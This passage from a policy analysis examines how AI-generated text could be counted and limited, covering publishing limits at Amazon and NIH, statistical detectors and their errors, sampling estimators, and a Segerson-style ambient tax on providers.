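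Refunds could reduce the unfairness. In *Amazon v Austro-Mechana* (2013), the Court of Justice accepted that a state may charge all buyers first and refund some later if charging only the buyers who should pay is impractical and the refund is effective. For AI-generated text, however, most buyers would have to prove that they had published none to get a refund.

A government could instead refund the levy to companies that keep audited records of the text they generate. Hosting companies buy many processors, so even a small host would have a reason to register and report. A host that sold unreported text to people avoiding a quota would lose the refund, but this would deter the host only if the levy cost more than it earned from those customers.

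## Limiting and counting text where it is published

A platform that carries other people's writing, such as an online bookshop or a social network, receives each text regardless of which model wrote it. It can therefore count text from local inference, which leaves no record at a provider or a hosting company. A platform can limit how much anyone submits, whether or not they use AI, or it can run each text through a detector and limit only the texts that look AI-generated.

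### Amazon's limit on new books

Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing lets authors sell books without a publishing house. In September 2023, it lowered its limit on new titles to three a day per user. The previous limit was higher, but Amazon would not disclose it, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Restricts Authors to Self-Publishing Three Books a Day*. Publishers Weekly reported that Amazon had not seen a spike in new books but wanted to prevent abuse. Amazon expected the change to affect very few publishers, who could ask for an exception.

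Amazon's later wording is vaguer. In October 2025, its help page *Create a Book* mentioned limits on how many titles a user could create at once and "within a specific period of time", without giving a number. Keeping the number secret makes it harder for spammers to stay just below the limit, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the limit is reasonable.

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, used Amazon's search pages to count new English-language e-books. The total rose from about 100,000 a month in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025, although a limit was in force for most of that time. The share of books in which a detector found AI text reached 30% in 2023 and passed 60% in 2025. According to FlowingData (2026), Amazon told the *New York Times* that its internal figures did not show such an increase, but it would not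 share them.

This increase shows that a limit per account doesn't cap the total number of books. At three titles a day, about 3,300 accounts could publish 300,000 books in a month. The increase doesn't prove that the limit failed, because nobody knows how many books people would have published without it.

Official registers did not show the growth, because many self-published authors never apply for an ISBN, the standard identifier for books. The number of ISBNs fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024, so a regulator who relied on them would have concluded that publishing was shrinking.

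Reimers and Waldfogel also give a reason not to tighten the limit. In their sample, books with detected AI text had 5.9 reader ratings on average, compared with 81.9 for the others, but a few found readers. They estimate that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, by about 7% in 2025. The number of human-written books was stable.

That estimate may be too favourable. In the simplest version of the model, surplus per person is proportional to

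ln(1 + Σ e^δ)

where δ is a book's appeal and the sum runs over all the books on offer. Every term in the sum is positive, so an extra book can never make buyers worse off. The formula doesn't subtract the time they spend sorting through bad books, which is one of the main harms a quota would address.

### Six grant applications a year

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, has a much stricter limit. Since September 2025, it has accepted at most six applications a year from each principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a project. NIH (2025) explained that AI tools had let investigators submit more than 40 distinct applications in one round, which could strain the review process.

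An investigator who used to submit 40 applications would have to cut that number by 85%, to six. The limit includes renewals and resubmissions, so resubmitting a rejected proposal uses one of the six. It exempts training and conference grants. Universities have had to adapt their procedures. For example, UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* counts applications by NIH's review rounds and asks investigators to certify that AI did not substantially develop their proposals.

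NIH rejects applications that AI substantially developed and uses detectors to look for them, but it can enforce its limit on applications without a detector. NIH expected the limit to affect relatively few people. No measurement of the limit's effect on reviewers' workload appears to be public.

arXiv's existing limit on how fast authors may submit suits it better than a small yearly allowance would, because a researcher may reasonably finish several papers in the same month.

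### How many accounts a spammer needs

A limit per account caps the total only if the number of accounts is limited too:

maximum volume = number of accounts × texts allowed per account

An account limited to three texts a day can publish 90 in a 30-day month, so the fast server in the earlier example, which generates 6.5 million texts a month, would need about 72,000 accounts to publish them all. If it wrote books of 40,000 tokens instead, it could produce 2,160 a day and would need only 720 accounts. A scientist who wanted to submit 40 grant applications under NIH's limit would need six colleagues willing to put their names on them.

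Opening the accounts could easily cost more than generating the text. At the price of GLM-5.2 used earlier, generating 6.5 million texts costs about $11,000. If each account cost more than 16 cents to open, the accounts would be the larger expense in the first month. But a spammer could reuse the accounts the next month, so the platform also has to find and close them.

The limit therefore depends on identity checks. According to Amazon's *Verify your identity*, the company may ask for a government-issued ID, and possibly a selfie, when someone opens an account or later. Amazon restricts the person's access to its publishing features until they pass, and may close the account if they fail. Amazon doesn't ask everyone, so a person with several accounts might avoid a check until something looks suspicious.

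Suppose a platform has 990,000 users who each publish 10 texts a month and 10,000 who each publish 1,000, for a total of 19.9 million texts. With good checks against extra accounts, a limit of 90 texts a month per user would reduce the total to 10.8 million, or by 46%, without affecting the 990,000 lighter users. If the checks were poor, each heavy publisher could open 11 more accounts and publish as much as before.

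Some of those heavy publishers may have good reasons to publish a lot. A news agency can easily produce more than three articles a day, and a small press may want to reissue a hundred old books at once. Exceptions solve this problem for publishers that a platform already trusts. A newcomer with an unusual but honest project has to persuade an employee who may have little time to look into it.

Identity checks also affect people who need anonymity. Amazon still allows pen names and companies, according to Jane Friedman, who writes about the publishing industry. If Amazon has checked an author's ID, it will know who wrote a book even when readers may not. That may be enough privacy for a novelist, but a dissident would face the same risks as at a hosting company that stores identity documents. A platform could reduce these risks by deleting the documents after the check and keeping only a code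 that reveals duplicate accounts.

### Detectors that need no watermark

A publishing limit that applies to everyone treats a human novelist and a content farm alike. To limit only AI-generated text, a platform needs a detector, and it can't rely on watermarks because much of the text from open-weight models has none. Other detectors look for statistical differences between human and AI-generated writing. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) describes two main kinds.

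One kind uses a language model to measure how predictable a text is. The simplest score is the average log-probability of its T tokens:

score = (1/T) Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)

Language models tend to choose probable words, so their text usually gets a higher score than human writing. The platform doesn't need the model that wrote the text, since another model can approximate the probabilities.

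A difficulty with this score is that an unusual subject makes any text less predictable. Binoculars, an open-source detector, corrects for this by using two models:

score = (how surprising the text is to model A) / (how surprising model B's predictions are to model A)

An unusual subject raises both numbers, so their ratio changes less. Binoculars flags a text if the ratio is below a threshold, which *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) set at 0.85.

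The other kind of detector is a model trained on examples of human and AI-generated text. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes two commercial ones, GPTZero and Pangram. Pangram is trained on human texts paired with closely matching AI-generated ones, so it should learn to recognise differences in writing rather than in subject.

Trained detectors perform well on ordinary AI-generated text. In the tests published with the new detector *MELD* (2026), Binoculars caught about 70% of AI-generated texts at a false positive rate of 1%, GPTZero caught about 96%, and detectors from Grammarly and QuillBot caught more than 99%. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 200 human texts and caught all the raw output of three recent models. With only 200 human texts, though, the true false positive rate could be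 as high as about 1.5%.

Detection is less accurate when AI rewrites human text. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested Pangram on scientific abstracts. The detector wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but the share of AI-rewritten abstracts it missed ranged from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used Pangram in 2026 to screen submissions to its position paper track.

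The share of abstracts that Pangram missed also depended strongly on which version of a language model had rewritten them. If a model that is harder to detect replaces a popular one, the count of AI-generated text may fall even though people are publishing more of it.

A detector's accuracy also depends on the language of the text. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested widely downloaded public detectors on Kazakh, and one of them flagged 81.4% of the human passages. Other detectors kept their false positive rates near 1% but missed much of the AI-generated text. Even within one language, strong trained detectors can mislabel human text from an unfamiliar field with high confidence, according to *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026). A platform would need to test its detector on the languages and kinds of text that its users publish.

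A quota would also need a rule for how much AI editing makes a text count as AI-generated. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) counts any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, even though the lightest edits changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram ignores editing below a threshold. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), also counting essays labelled "mixed" and accepting less confident results raised GPTZero's false positive rate about tenfold. A quota that included lightly edited text would therefore wrongly count more human writing.

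Checking all 100 million texts in the invented month would cost about $15 million at Pangram's list price. *Frontier models need only one text* gives that price as 5 cents per 100 words, and a text of 400 tokens has about 300 words. The paper also used general-purpose language models as detectors. One of them, Sol, cost about a fourteenth as much as Pangram per document, so checking every text with it would cost roughly $1 million.

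### Text from fine-tuned models

Dawkins and colleagues tested whether a model's openness itself makes its text harder to detect. They generated 505,159 social media posts with two of OpenAI's closed GPT models and two of Meta's open-weight Llama models, using both the originals and fine-tuned copies. When its makers could train it on similar posts, the best detector identified posts from the original models with up to 99% accuracy, so text from an open-weight model isn't necessarily hard to recognise.

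Detection accuracy fell sharply for the fine-tuned copies, whether the original model was open or closed. It was especially low for detectors that had no access to the altered model, which is normally the case for a platform. People did no better in a study with 250 participants, who told posts by a fine-tuned GPT-4o from human ones with 54% accuracy, barely better than guessing.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a larger drop in detection rates. The researchers compared literary passages of up to 450 words by trained writers with AI passages, all in the styles of well-known authors. When the models worked from instructions and examples, Pangram flagged 97% of the AI passages and GPTZero flagged 91%. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on individual authors' books, the rates fell to 3% and 0%. Neither detector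 flagged any human passage at the threshold the researchers used.

The researchers aimed to imitate authors, not to fool detectors. Their results suggest that fine-tuning removed habits, such as frequent clichés, that detectors and expert readers notice. Literary passages may be a special case, and a model trained to write product reviews might keep more of those habits. Still, Dawkins and colleagues found the same kind of weakness in very different text.

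ChatGPT is a closed model, so its provider could still count the fine-tuned text that a platform missed. With local inference, nobody would.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of the texts from unmodified models, 3% of those from fine-tuned ones, and wrongly flags 1% of human texts. The invented month has 40 million AI-generated texts and 60 million human ones, and the detector's count depends on how many of the AI-generated texts come from fine-tuned models:

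| Texts from fine-tuned models | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Total count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 34.3 million | 0.6 million | 34.9 million |
| 12 million | 27.0 million | 0.6 million | 27.6 million |
| 20 million | 19.6 million | 0.6 million | 20.2 million |

In the first row, the detector finds 86% of the AI-generated texts, more than the 70% that closed providers' accounts would cover. But if a quota led publishers to switch to fine-tuned models, the count could fall by more than 40% without any reduction in AI-generated text.

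### False positives and appeals

In every row, the detector wrongly counts 600,000 human texts as AI-generated. If Pangram's result on scientific abstracts held for all human writing, the number would be only 12,000. But that result is based on one error in 5,000 abstracts, so the true error rate could be as high as 0.11%, or 66,000 texts.

A quota on AI-generated text can tolerate scattered detection errors better than a ban can. Suppose a platform allows each account ten AI-generated texts a month, and a journalist publishes 200 articles without using AI. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% would flag two of them on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that it flags more than ten is less than one in 100,000.

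But a detector that misreads someone's style will probably do so repeatedly, so a low average error rate can hide serious unfairness to a small group. A person writing in Kazakh on a platform that used the worst detector in the Kazakh test could expect about 160 flags in 200 articles. The journalist would reach the limit within days, while most other users would never notice a problem.

An appeal can correct some of these errors, but it is hard for authors to prove that they did not use AI. Dated drafts and notes are useful evidence, though not everyone keeps them and a language model could write them too. A conversation can show that an author understands the text, but someone can understand a text without having written it.

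Providers' records are mainly useful for confirming that a platform was right to flag a text as AI-generated. If the text contains a watermark or matches a provider's log, the platform has good evidence that AI helped to write it. If the platform finds neither, the author may still have used an open-weight model.

Appeals would also take a lot of work. If a tenth of the wrongly flagged texts led to an appeal, and each appeal took 15 minutes, reviewers would spend 15,000 hours a month on them, which is full-time work for about 94 people. Publishers of AI-generated text could appeal too. In the first row of the table, if they appealed 1% of the correctly flagged texts, they would add 343,000 cases, and about 85% of all appeals would be unjustified.

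### What the law requires of platforms

The EU's AI Act does not require a platform that only carries other people's content to label it. The European Commission explains in its guidelines that such a platform is not a deployer, because it has no authority over how people use the AI system. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve existing marks and help users detect AI-generated content, where this is proportionate and feasible.

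A website that uses AI to write its own articles is a deployer and must disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest. The duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control, and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Counting these disclosures would therefore miss AI-generated articles from newsrooms with editors and from sites that ignore the law.

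California puts direct duties on large platforms from 1 January 2027. AGORA's copy of AB 853, as enacted before the 2026 amendments, covers social networks, file-sharing sites, mass messaging services and search engines with more than 2 million monthly users. These platforms must check content for provenance data, which records where the content came from and how it was changed, and show users what they find. They may not knowingly remove the data if keeping it is technically feasible.

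The check covers only data in a widely adopted standard format, and plain text usually has no such data. The law also doesn't require platforms to judge unmarked text, so a compliant platform could publish an article from an open-weight model without anyone counting it.

China's rules go further, under the same labelling measures that apply to app stores. A platform must check a file's metadata for a hidden label and tell the public when it finds one. If it finds none, it labels the content as possibly AI-generated when the user declares that AI generated it, and as suspected AI-generated when the user declares nothing but the platform detects other signs of AI generation.

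That last category matters most for text, which easily loses its metadata. The "suspected" label lets a platform admit uncertainty, but anyone counting would still have to decide whether a suspected text counts as one, zero or a fraction. The measures don't set a maximum error rate for the detectors, so totals from two platforms might not be comparable.

### The case for a duty to check

Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem*, argue that the law should require platforms to check every post whenever reliable detectors are available. They expect schools and many companies to use detectors voluntarily, because their reputations depend on knowing who did the work. Social media companies have less reason to use them, because US law generally doesn't hold them responsible for what users post, and users can gain income or influence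 by posting more.

Under the proposal, platforms would label AI-generated posts but usually leave them up. They would remove groups of accounts that one person or organisation uses to push a shared goal with AI-generated posts. They would also limit the spread of posts from users who post large amounts only to attract attention and advertising money, and could tighten the limit as the number of posts grows. Platforms would publish the total amount of AI-generated content and report changes in it, for example around elections.

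Knott and colleagues suggest something close to a quota, in which a regulator could limit the amount of AI-generated content on a whole platform, much as governments limit pollution from heavy industry. In a footnote, they raise the idea of a cap for each provider of content but leave it for later work.

Reducing a post's reach has advantages over blocking it. Suppose a platform lets an account's first ten AI-generated posts spread normally. Once the account has made more than ten, each gets 10/n of its normal reach, where n is the number of such posts. A user with 1,000 of them would then reach about as many people as a user with ten, and would gain nothing by posting more. A wrongly flagged author would lose some readers but could still publish. The rule also limits what readers see, which is the right thing to limit when feeds are crowded. Like a limit on submissions, it fails if people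 can easily open more accounts.

One objection to restricting AI-generated posts is that it limits free speech. Knott and colleagues reply that someone who posts text written entirely by AI has distributed it but not expressed it, so restricting the post may not restrict that person's expression. They accept that this argument weakens as the person contributes more to the text. It is also weaker when the person asked for the text and agrees with it, since people also express themselves by sharing other people's words.

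The proposal depends on reliable detectors, and the tests on fine-tuned models suggest that platforms lack them for some AI-generated text. Knott and colleagues consider false positives especially harmful and want detectors to minimise them, even though false negatives mislead readers. When detection is unreliable, they propose that platforms warn users that an unlabelled post may still be AI-generated. The warning is sensible for readers, but a quota would still be based on an incomplete count.

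They also recommend banning the release of new frontier (best-performing) open-weight models. They argue that such models make detection rules harder to enforce and make it easier to study how detectors fail. Like a compulsory watermark, a ban would not affect models already in circulation. It also would not have prevented the result of Chakrabarty and colleagues, who fine-tuned a closed model through its provider's service.

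### Text outside the large platforms

People can also publish on their own websites, where no platform receives the text first. The CopyCop network set up hundreds of its own news sites. If 10 million of the invented month's 40 million AI-generated texts appeared on independent sites, even perfect counts at every platform would cover 75% of them.

Search engines could fill part of this gap, because they read sites to list them. Knott and colleagues want search engines to exclude sites that publish large amounts of AI-generated text without disclosing it, and to report how much they find. Excluding these sites would reduce their visitors from search but would not stop people from reaching them through links or messages. Search engines also don't list every page.

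If the same article appears on ten platforms, adding the platforms' counts together counts it ten times. That is correct for a quota on moderators' workload, because each platform has to deal with its own copy. A regulator who wanted to know how many different texts people had published would need to match the copies, so the platforms would have to share the texts or fingerprints of them.

Text in email and private messages is harder to count and limit. An email service can scan messages for spam, but the operator of an end-to-end encrypted messaging service can't read its users' messages. California's definition of a mass messaging platform covers services that let a user send content to more than 100 people at once, but a duty to look for provenance data doesn't give the operator access to encrypted text. A quota on public text could leave out private conversations without much loss. Newsletters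 and large group chats are harder to classify as public or private, because a single message can reach more people than most public posts.

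## Estimating the total from samples of published text

Platforms, providers and hosting companies each see only part of what people publish. A regulator can estimate the total amount of AI-generated text by drawing a random sample of public texts, running a detector on it and scaling up the result. The regulator needs to know only what share of the texts is AI-generated, not which ones, and even an unreliable detector can be used to estimate that share.

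### Correcting for the detector's errors

A detector flags some AI-generated texts correctly and some human texts by mistake. If π is the true share of AI-generated texts, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

flagged share = πd + (1 − π)f

Solving for π gives the correction:

π = (flagged share − f) / (d − f)

Epidemiologists use the same formula, which they call the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, is about this estimator.

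In the invented month, 40 million of the 100 million public texts are AI-generated. Suppose a regulator samples 10,000 texts and uses a detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The detector would flag about 3,600 of the 4,000 AI-generated texts and 60 of the 6,000 human ones, or 36.6% of the sample. Correcting for the detector's errors gives an AI-generated share of (36.6% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 40%. The estimate varies from sample to sample, but 95% of samples would put the total within about 1.1 million of the true 40 million. At Pangram's list price, checking the sample would cost about $1,500, compared with $15 million for all 100 million texts.

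A weaker detector makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided the regulator knows the error rates. If the detector caught only 50% of AI-generated texts, the margin of error would grow from 1.1 million to 1.6 million. Assuming a wrong error rate does more harm because it biases the estimate. If the regulator assumed a false positive rate of 1% and the true rate were 4.5%, the estimate would be about 42.4 million however many texts the regulator checked.

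In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set a detector to flag 1% of the human-written texts in a standard test collection, but it flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022, when the web contained very little AI-generated text.

### Estimating the share from word frequencies

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimated the share without classifying any text. They studied peer reviews, the reports that experts write on papers submitted to a conference or journal. Their method works as follows:

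1. They collected reviews from before ChatGPT's release and had a language model write its own reviews of papers.
2. For each adjective, they measured how often it appeared in human sentences and in AI-generated ones.
3. From these frequencies, they calculated how probable any sentence x would be if a person had written it, P(x), and if AI had, Q(x).
4. They looked for the AI-generated share, α, that made the sentences in a new collection most probable.

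The last step means choosing α to maximise

L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)]

where the sum runs over the sentences in the new collection. A single adjective shows how this works. Suppose "meticulous" appears in 0.1% of human sentences, 2% of AI-generated ones and 0.48% of those in the new collection. The best fit is α = 20%, because 80% of 0.1% plus 20% of 2% is 0.48%. With only one word, the method gives the same answer as the correction for detector errors, with the word acting as the detector. Using all the adjectives makes the estimate far more precise.

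Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures with known AI-generated shares of 0% to 25%. The estimates were within 1.8 percentage points of the true share for two conferences and within 2.4 points for a third. Of the methods they tried that classified texts individually, the best was off by up to 6.2 points on the first conference's reviews.

They then applied the method to reviews written in the first year after ChatGPT's release. They estimated that substantial use of AI accounted for between 6.5% of the text (at CoRL, a robotics conference) and 16.9% (at EMNLP, a conference on language processing). They found no significant increase in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals. Correcting typos and grammar with ChatGPT barely raised the estimate, but using a language model to expand an outline into a full review did count. It would be reasonable for a quota to make the same distinction.

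The method still depends on having the right examples of AI-generated text. If a new model rarely uses "meticulous", its text will look human. Liang and colleagues advise choosing the language model most like the one people probably used.

### Recent estimates for the web and newspapers

Visokay and colleagues produced the newest estimate for the whole web. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They ran an open-weight version of Pangram on every page and Binoculars on pages that contained English. After correcting for errors, they estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, with a 95% range of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

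The share varied widely between kinds of pages:

| Pages, August 2026 | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com addresses | 29.5% |
| .gov addresses | 5.8% |
| Sites with the most important links | 11.6% |
| Sites with the least important links | 27.5% |

A regulator who sampled mainly well-known sites would therefore get a figure that was much too low.

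The correction matters most on pages that mix English with another language. The open-weight Pangram flagged 28.5% of such pages from before 2022, and the errors clustered on particular sites, perhaps because page templates triggered the detector. To check that these were errors, the researchers ran the commercial version of Pangram on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged only two, and neither was among the 1,593 that the open-weight version had flagged.

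The detection rate is harder to establish, because nobody has a large set of web pages known to be AI-generated. Visokay and colleagues had to use collections of AI-generated text made for testing detectors. The open-weight Pangram caught 72% of the AI-generated texts in a large English collection, mostly from models of around 2023, but only 36% of those in other languages. The researchers' model allows the detection rate on real pages to differ somewhat from these figures, but they have to assume that the difference is small, because a fall in the detection rate looks the same in the data as a fall in the share of AI-generated text.

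The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the range of 22.9% to 24.4%. If the detector caught 60% rather than 72% of the AI-generated text on English-only pages, the simple formula would give a share of about 40% for those pages instead of 33%.

Setting a monthly quota would also require the AI share of new texts, whereas the 24% includes old pages still online. Visokay and colleagues cite two studies of new texts. Dolezal and colleagues (2026) found that about 35% of new English pages saved by the Internet Archive were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, but didn't correct for detector errors. Russell and colleagues studied 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in summer 2025. About 9% showed signs of AI use, mostly in small local papers.

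By then, detectors had found AI text in more than 60% of new e-books, so a regulator could not apply one figure to all kinds of text. Common Crawl excludes pages behind logins, content inside apps and much of social media. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters, about 80 English words, because detectors are unreliable on short texts. A regulator would therefore need separate samples from the platforms to cover posts and reviews.

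### Finding the uncounted part by subtraction

A regulator can estimate the number of uncounted texts by subtracting the number that providers report from the estimated total. In the invented month, closed providers account for 28 million of the 40 million AI-generated texts, which leaves 12 million uncounted.

The sampling error of 1.1 million is less than 3% of the total but about 9% of the remainder. If hosting companies also report their 8 million texts, only the 4 million from local inference remain, and the same error is more than a quarter of that.

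An unexpectedly low detection rate on open-weight text would be a bigger problem. Suppose the detector catches 90% of the closed providers' texts but only 50% of texts from open-weight models. It would flag 31.8% of the sample. A regulator who assumed a 90% detection rate for all AI text would estimate the total at 34.6 million and the remainder at 6.6 million. The total would be 13% too low, but the remainder would be 45% too low, because the providers' count is exact, so the whole error falls on the unreported text. If the regulator also subtracted the hosting companies' 8 million, the estimate for local inference would be minus 1.4 million.

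The subtraction also assumes that both figures cover the same texts, but providers' totals include unpublished text and the sample may include several copies of one article. A regulator could avoid some of these problems by running the providers' watermark detectors on the sample. If, after correction, 28% of the sampled texts carried a watermark and 40% were AI-generated, 12% would be AI-generated without a watermark. Copies and missing websites would affect both figures alike. However, the 12% would include text that had lost its watermark through heavy editing.

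### Samples of known origin

To fix the detection rate, a regulator needs texts whose origin is certain. Open-weight models have an advantage here, because the regulator can download them, generate text and measure how much of it the detector catches, all without the developer's help. It can then use separate detection rates for the two kinds of text:

u = (flagged share − c·d₁ − (1 − c)·f) / (d₂ − f)

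Here u is the uncounted share of public texts, c is the share that providers report, d₁ is the detection rate on the providers' text and d₂ is the rate on open-weight text. With the figures from the last example (31.8% flagged, c = 28%, d₁ = 90%, d₂ = 50% and f = 1%), u is 12%, which is correct. The sampling error on 10,000 texts would be about 1.9 million.

The estimate would improve even if the regulator measured d₂ imperfectly. If the true rate were 40% and the regulator used 50%, it would estimate the remainder at about 9.6 million, which is too low but much closer to the true 12 million than the 6.6 million from the simple correction.

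The reference texts have to resemble what people publish, including the editing. One way to get such texts is to pay people to write with AI and record what the model contributed. Visokay and colleagues tested their detectors on such a collection of 258 essays and scientific texts, which recruited authors wrote with current models. The open-weight Pangram flagged 94% of them and Binoculars 34%, although the two had caught nearly the same share of fully AI-generated English text. A regulator who tested the detectors only on fully AI-generated text would have missed this difference.

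The regulator would need to add new texts whenever a popular model came out, and keep the old ones as long as people used the older models. It would also need texts in more languages, because more than half of the non-English pages in the web sample were in languages that none of the researchers' test collections covered. For human writing, text from before 2022 is a good starting point, but it may become less representative as people's subjects and style change.

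Better reference samples can't help much if the detector almost never recognises the text. Pangram detected 3% of the text from models fine-tuned on authors' books. At that rate, the sampling error on the uncounted part would be about 43 million texts, more than all the AI-generated text in the invented month.

### Assigning text to model families

A regulator could measure open-weight text more directly if the writing showed which model had produced it. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified the right chatbot for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for random guessing. Much of the signal was in word choice, since a classifier trained on answers with their words shuffled still reached 88.9%. Accuracy fell only to 91.4% when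 another model paraphrased the answers, although the researchers had retrained the classifier on paraphrased answers.

Real texts would be harder to classify because they include writing by people and by models missing from the training data, and the test included neither. When the researchers left Grok out of the training data, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. It could similarly attribute a new open-weight model's text to a closed provider, inflating that provider's count.

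Fine-tuning can also make models harder to tell apart. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two open-weight models, Llama and Gemma, on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. They also fine-tuned one copy of a third model, Qwen, on Llama's answers and another copy on Gemma's, and the classifier told the two copies apart with 98.9% accuracy. A model's writing therefore seems to depend heavily on the text it was last trained on, and it may be a poor guide to whose weights someone started from.

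A regulator could correct for these mistakes the same way it would for a detector's. Suppose 30% of AI-generated texts come from open-weight models and the rest from closed models, and a classifier labels 59.8% of each group correctly. The classifier would label about 46% of the texts as open-weight, and the correction would recover the true 30%. But with 3,660 texts, the corrected estimate would have a sampling error of about 8 percentage points.

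Even a perfect classifier would not show where a model had run. A text in DeepSeek's style could come from DeepSeek's own service, a hosting company or someone's computer.

### Tying a quota to the measured total

An estimate of the total would let a regulator limit all AI-generated text, not just the text that providers report. Suppose the limit is 32 million texts a month and 12 million are uncounted. Closed providers would then have to cut their combined output from 28 million to 20 million.

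Closed providers publish 28 million texts. If half of the texts they cut reappeared on uncounted systems, they would have to cut 16 million, leaving 12 million, to bring the total down to 32 million. In general, if a share s of the cut texts moves to uncounted systems, the providers have to cut 8 million / (1 − s). If s is above about 71%, that is more than the 28 million they publish, so no quota on closed providers could meet the limit.

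#### Segerson's scheme

Economists studied a similar problem with farms. Fertiliser and soil wash into a stream from many fields, and an inspector can measure the pollution in the water but not how much came from each farm. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, proposed charging every suspected polluter according to the total, in a paper that became a journal article in 1988. Each polluter's payment is

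payment = t(x − target) + k if x is above the target

payment = t(x − target) if x is at or below it

Here x is the measured pollution, t is a rate per unit and k is a fixed penalty. The regulator can use t, k or both, and set them differently for each polluter. If pollution falls below the target, the first part becomes a subsidy. Karp, another economist, calls the version with only t an "ambient tax".

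Suppose five closed providers must each pay 1 cent for every text above a target total of 32 million, with no fixed penalty. At a measured total of 40 million, each pays $80,000. If one provider's cuts lower the total by a million, that provider saves $10,000, as it would under a tax on its own texts. If the five split a single bill instead, it would save only $2,000, and each would be tempted to leave the cutting to the others. The scheme avoids this by charging every provider for the whole excess, so it collects $400,000 instead of the $80,000 it would collect by charging for each excess text once. Segerson sees no reason why the payments should add up to the damage.

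One advantage of the scheme over an ordinary quota is that a provider has no reason to cut texts that its users would then generate at home on uncounted systems, because the measured total would stay the same.

#### Whether its conditions hold for text

The scheme requires a regulator to know who the likely contributors are. A regulator can easily list the farms beside a stream, or the main closed providers and hosting companies, but not the people who run models at home. It may also be unable to regulate foreign hosts, even when it knows about them.

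Each contributor also has to be able to change the total noticeably. A large provider can, but a small hosting company that publishes 100,000 texts a month could lower its bill by at most $1,000 at 1 cent per text, while sampling error alone would change the bill by up to about $11,000 in either direction. Segerson assumes that polluters care only about their average payment, but a small company might not survive a few months in which sampling error raises its bill.

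Segerson acknowledges that polluters may have to pay for things they can't control, such as the weather. For a provider, the equivalent is text that other people generate on their own machines. Good and bad weather tend to balance out over time, but local inference could keep growing and raise every provider's bill year after year.

The regulator would also need to know what it costs each contributor to cut back and how much damage an additional text does, which nobody has measured.

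The measurement is another weakness, because a provider could make its text harder to detect, whereas a farmer can't easily hide pollution from a water test. If poor detection lowered the estimate from 40 million to 34.6 million, each provider's bill would fall from $80,000 to $26,000 without any reduction in text.

#### Who could pay

Since the regulator can't bill unknown local users, it would have to charge someone else for their text. Developers of open-weight models are easier to find, but they have little control over how much text people generate with a model after its release. A charge might discourage them from releasing new models, which would also affect everyone who uses open-weight models for research or private work. A levy on equipment would reach local users, but they would pay the same however much they published.

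Large platforms fit the conditions better, because they are few and each can limit what appears on its site. But a platform can also estimate how much AI-generated text it carries by sampling its own posts, so a regulator could charge it for that text directly and would not need to make it pay for text on other platforms. Neither approach would cover independent websites.

Providers would have a strong objection to paying for other people's output. If they cut their output by 8 million texts and people generated the same number on local machines instead, each provider would still pay $80,000. They would also be paying for text from competitors' models, which are free to download and which the charge makes more attractive. A company could reasonably argue that this punishes it for remaining identifiable.

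Segerson and Wu (2006) studied a milder version in which the threat of the tax encourages polluters to cut back voluntarily. Whether they meet the target in the cheapest way depends partly on whether the regulator can apply the tax retroactively. For AI-generated text, a regulator could use such a threat to get providers to supply reference texts and keep their watermarks detectable. Providers could do both regardless of how much text other people generated, so it would be fairer to judge them on these two actions than on the total.
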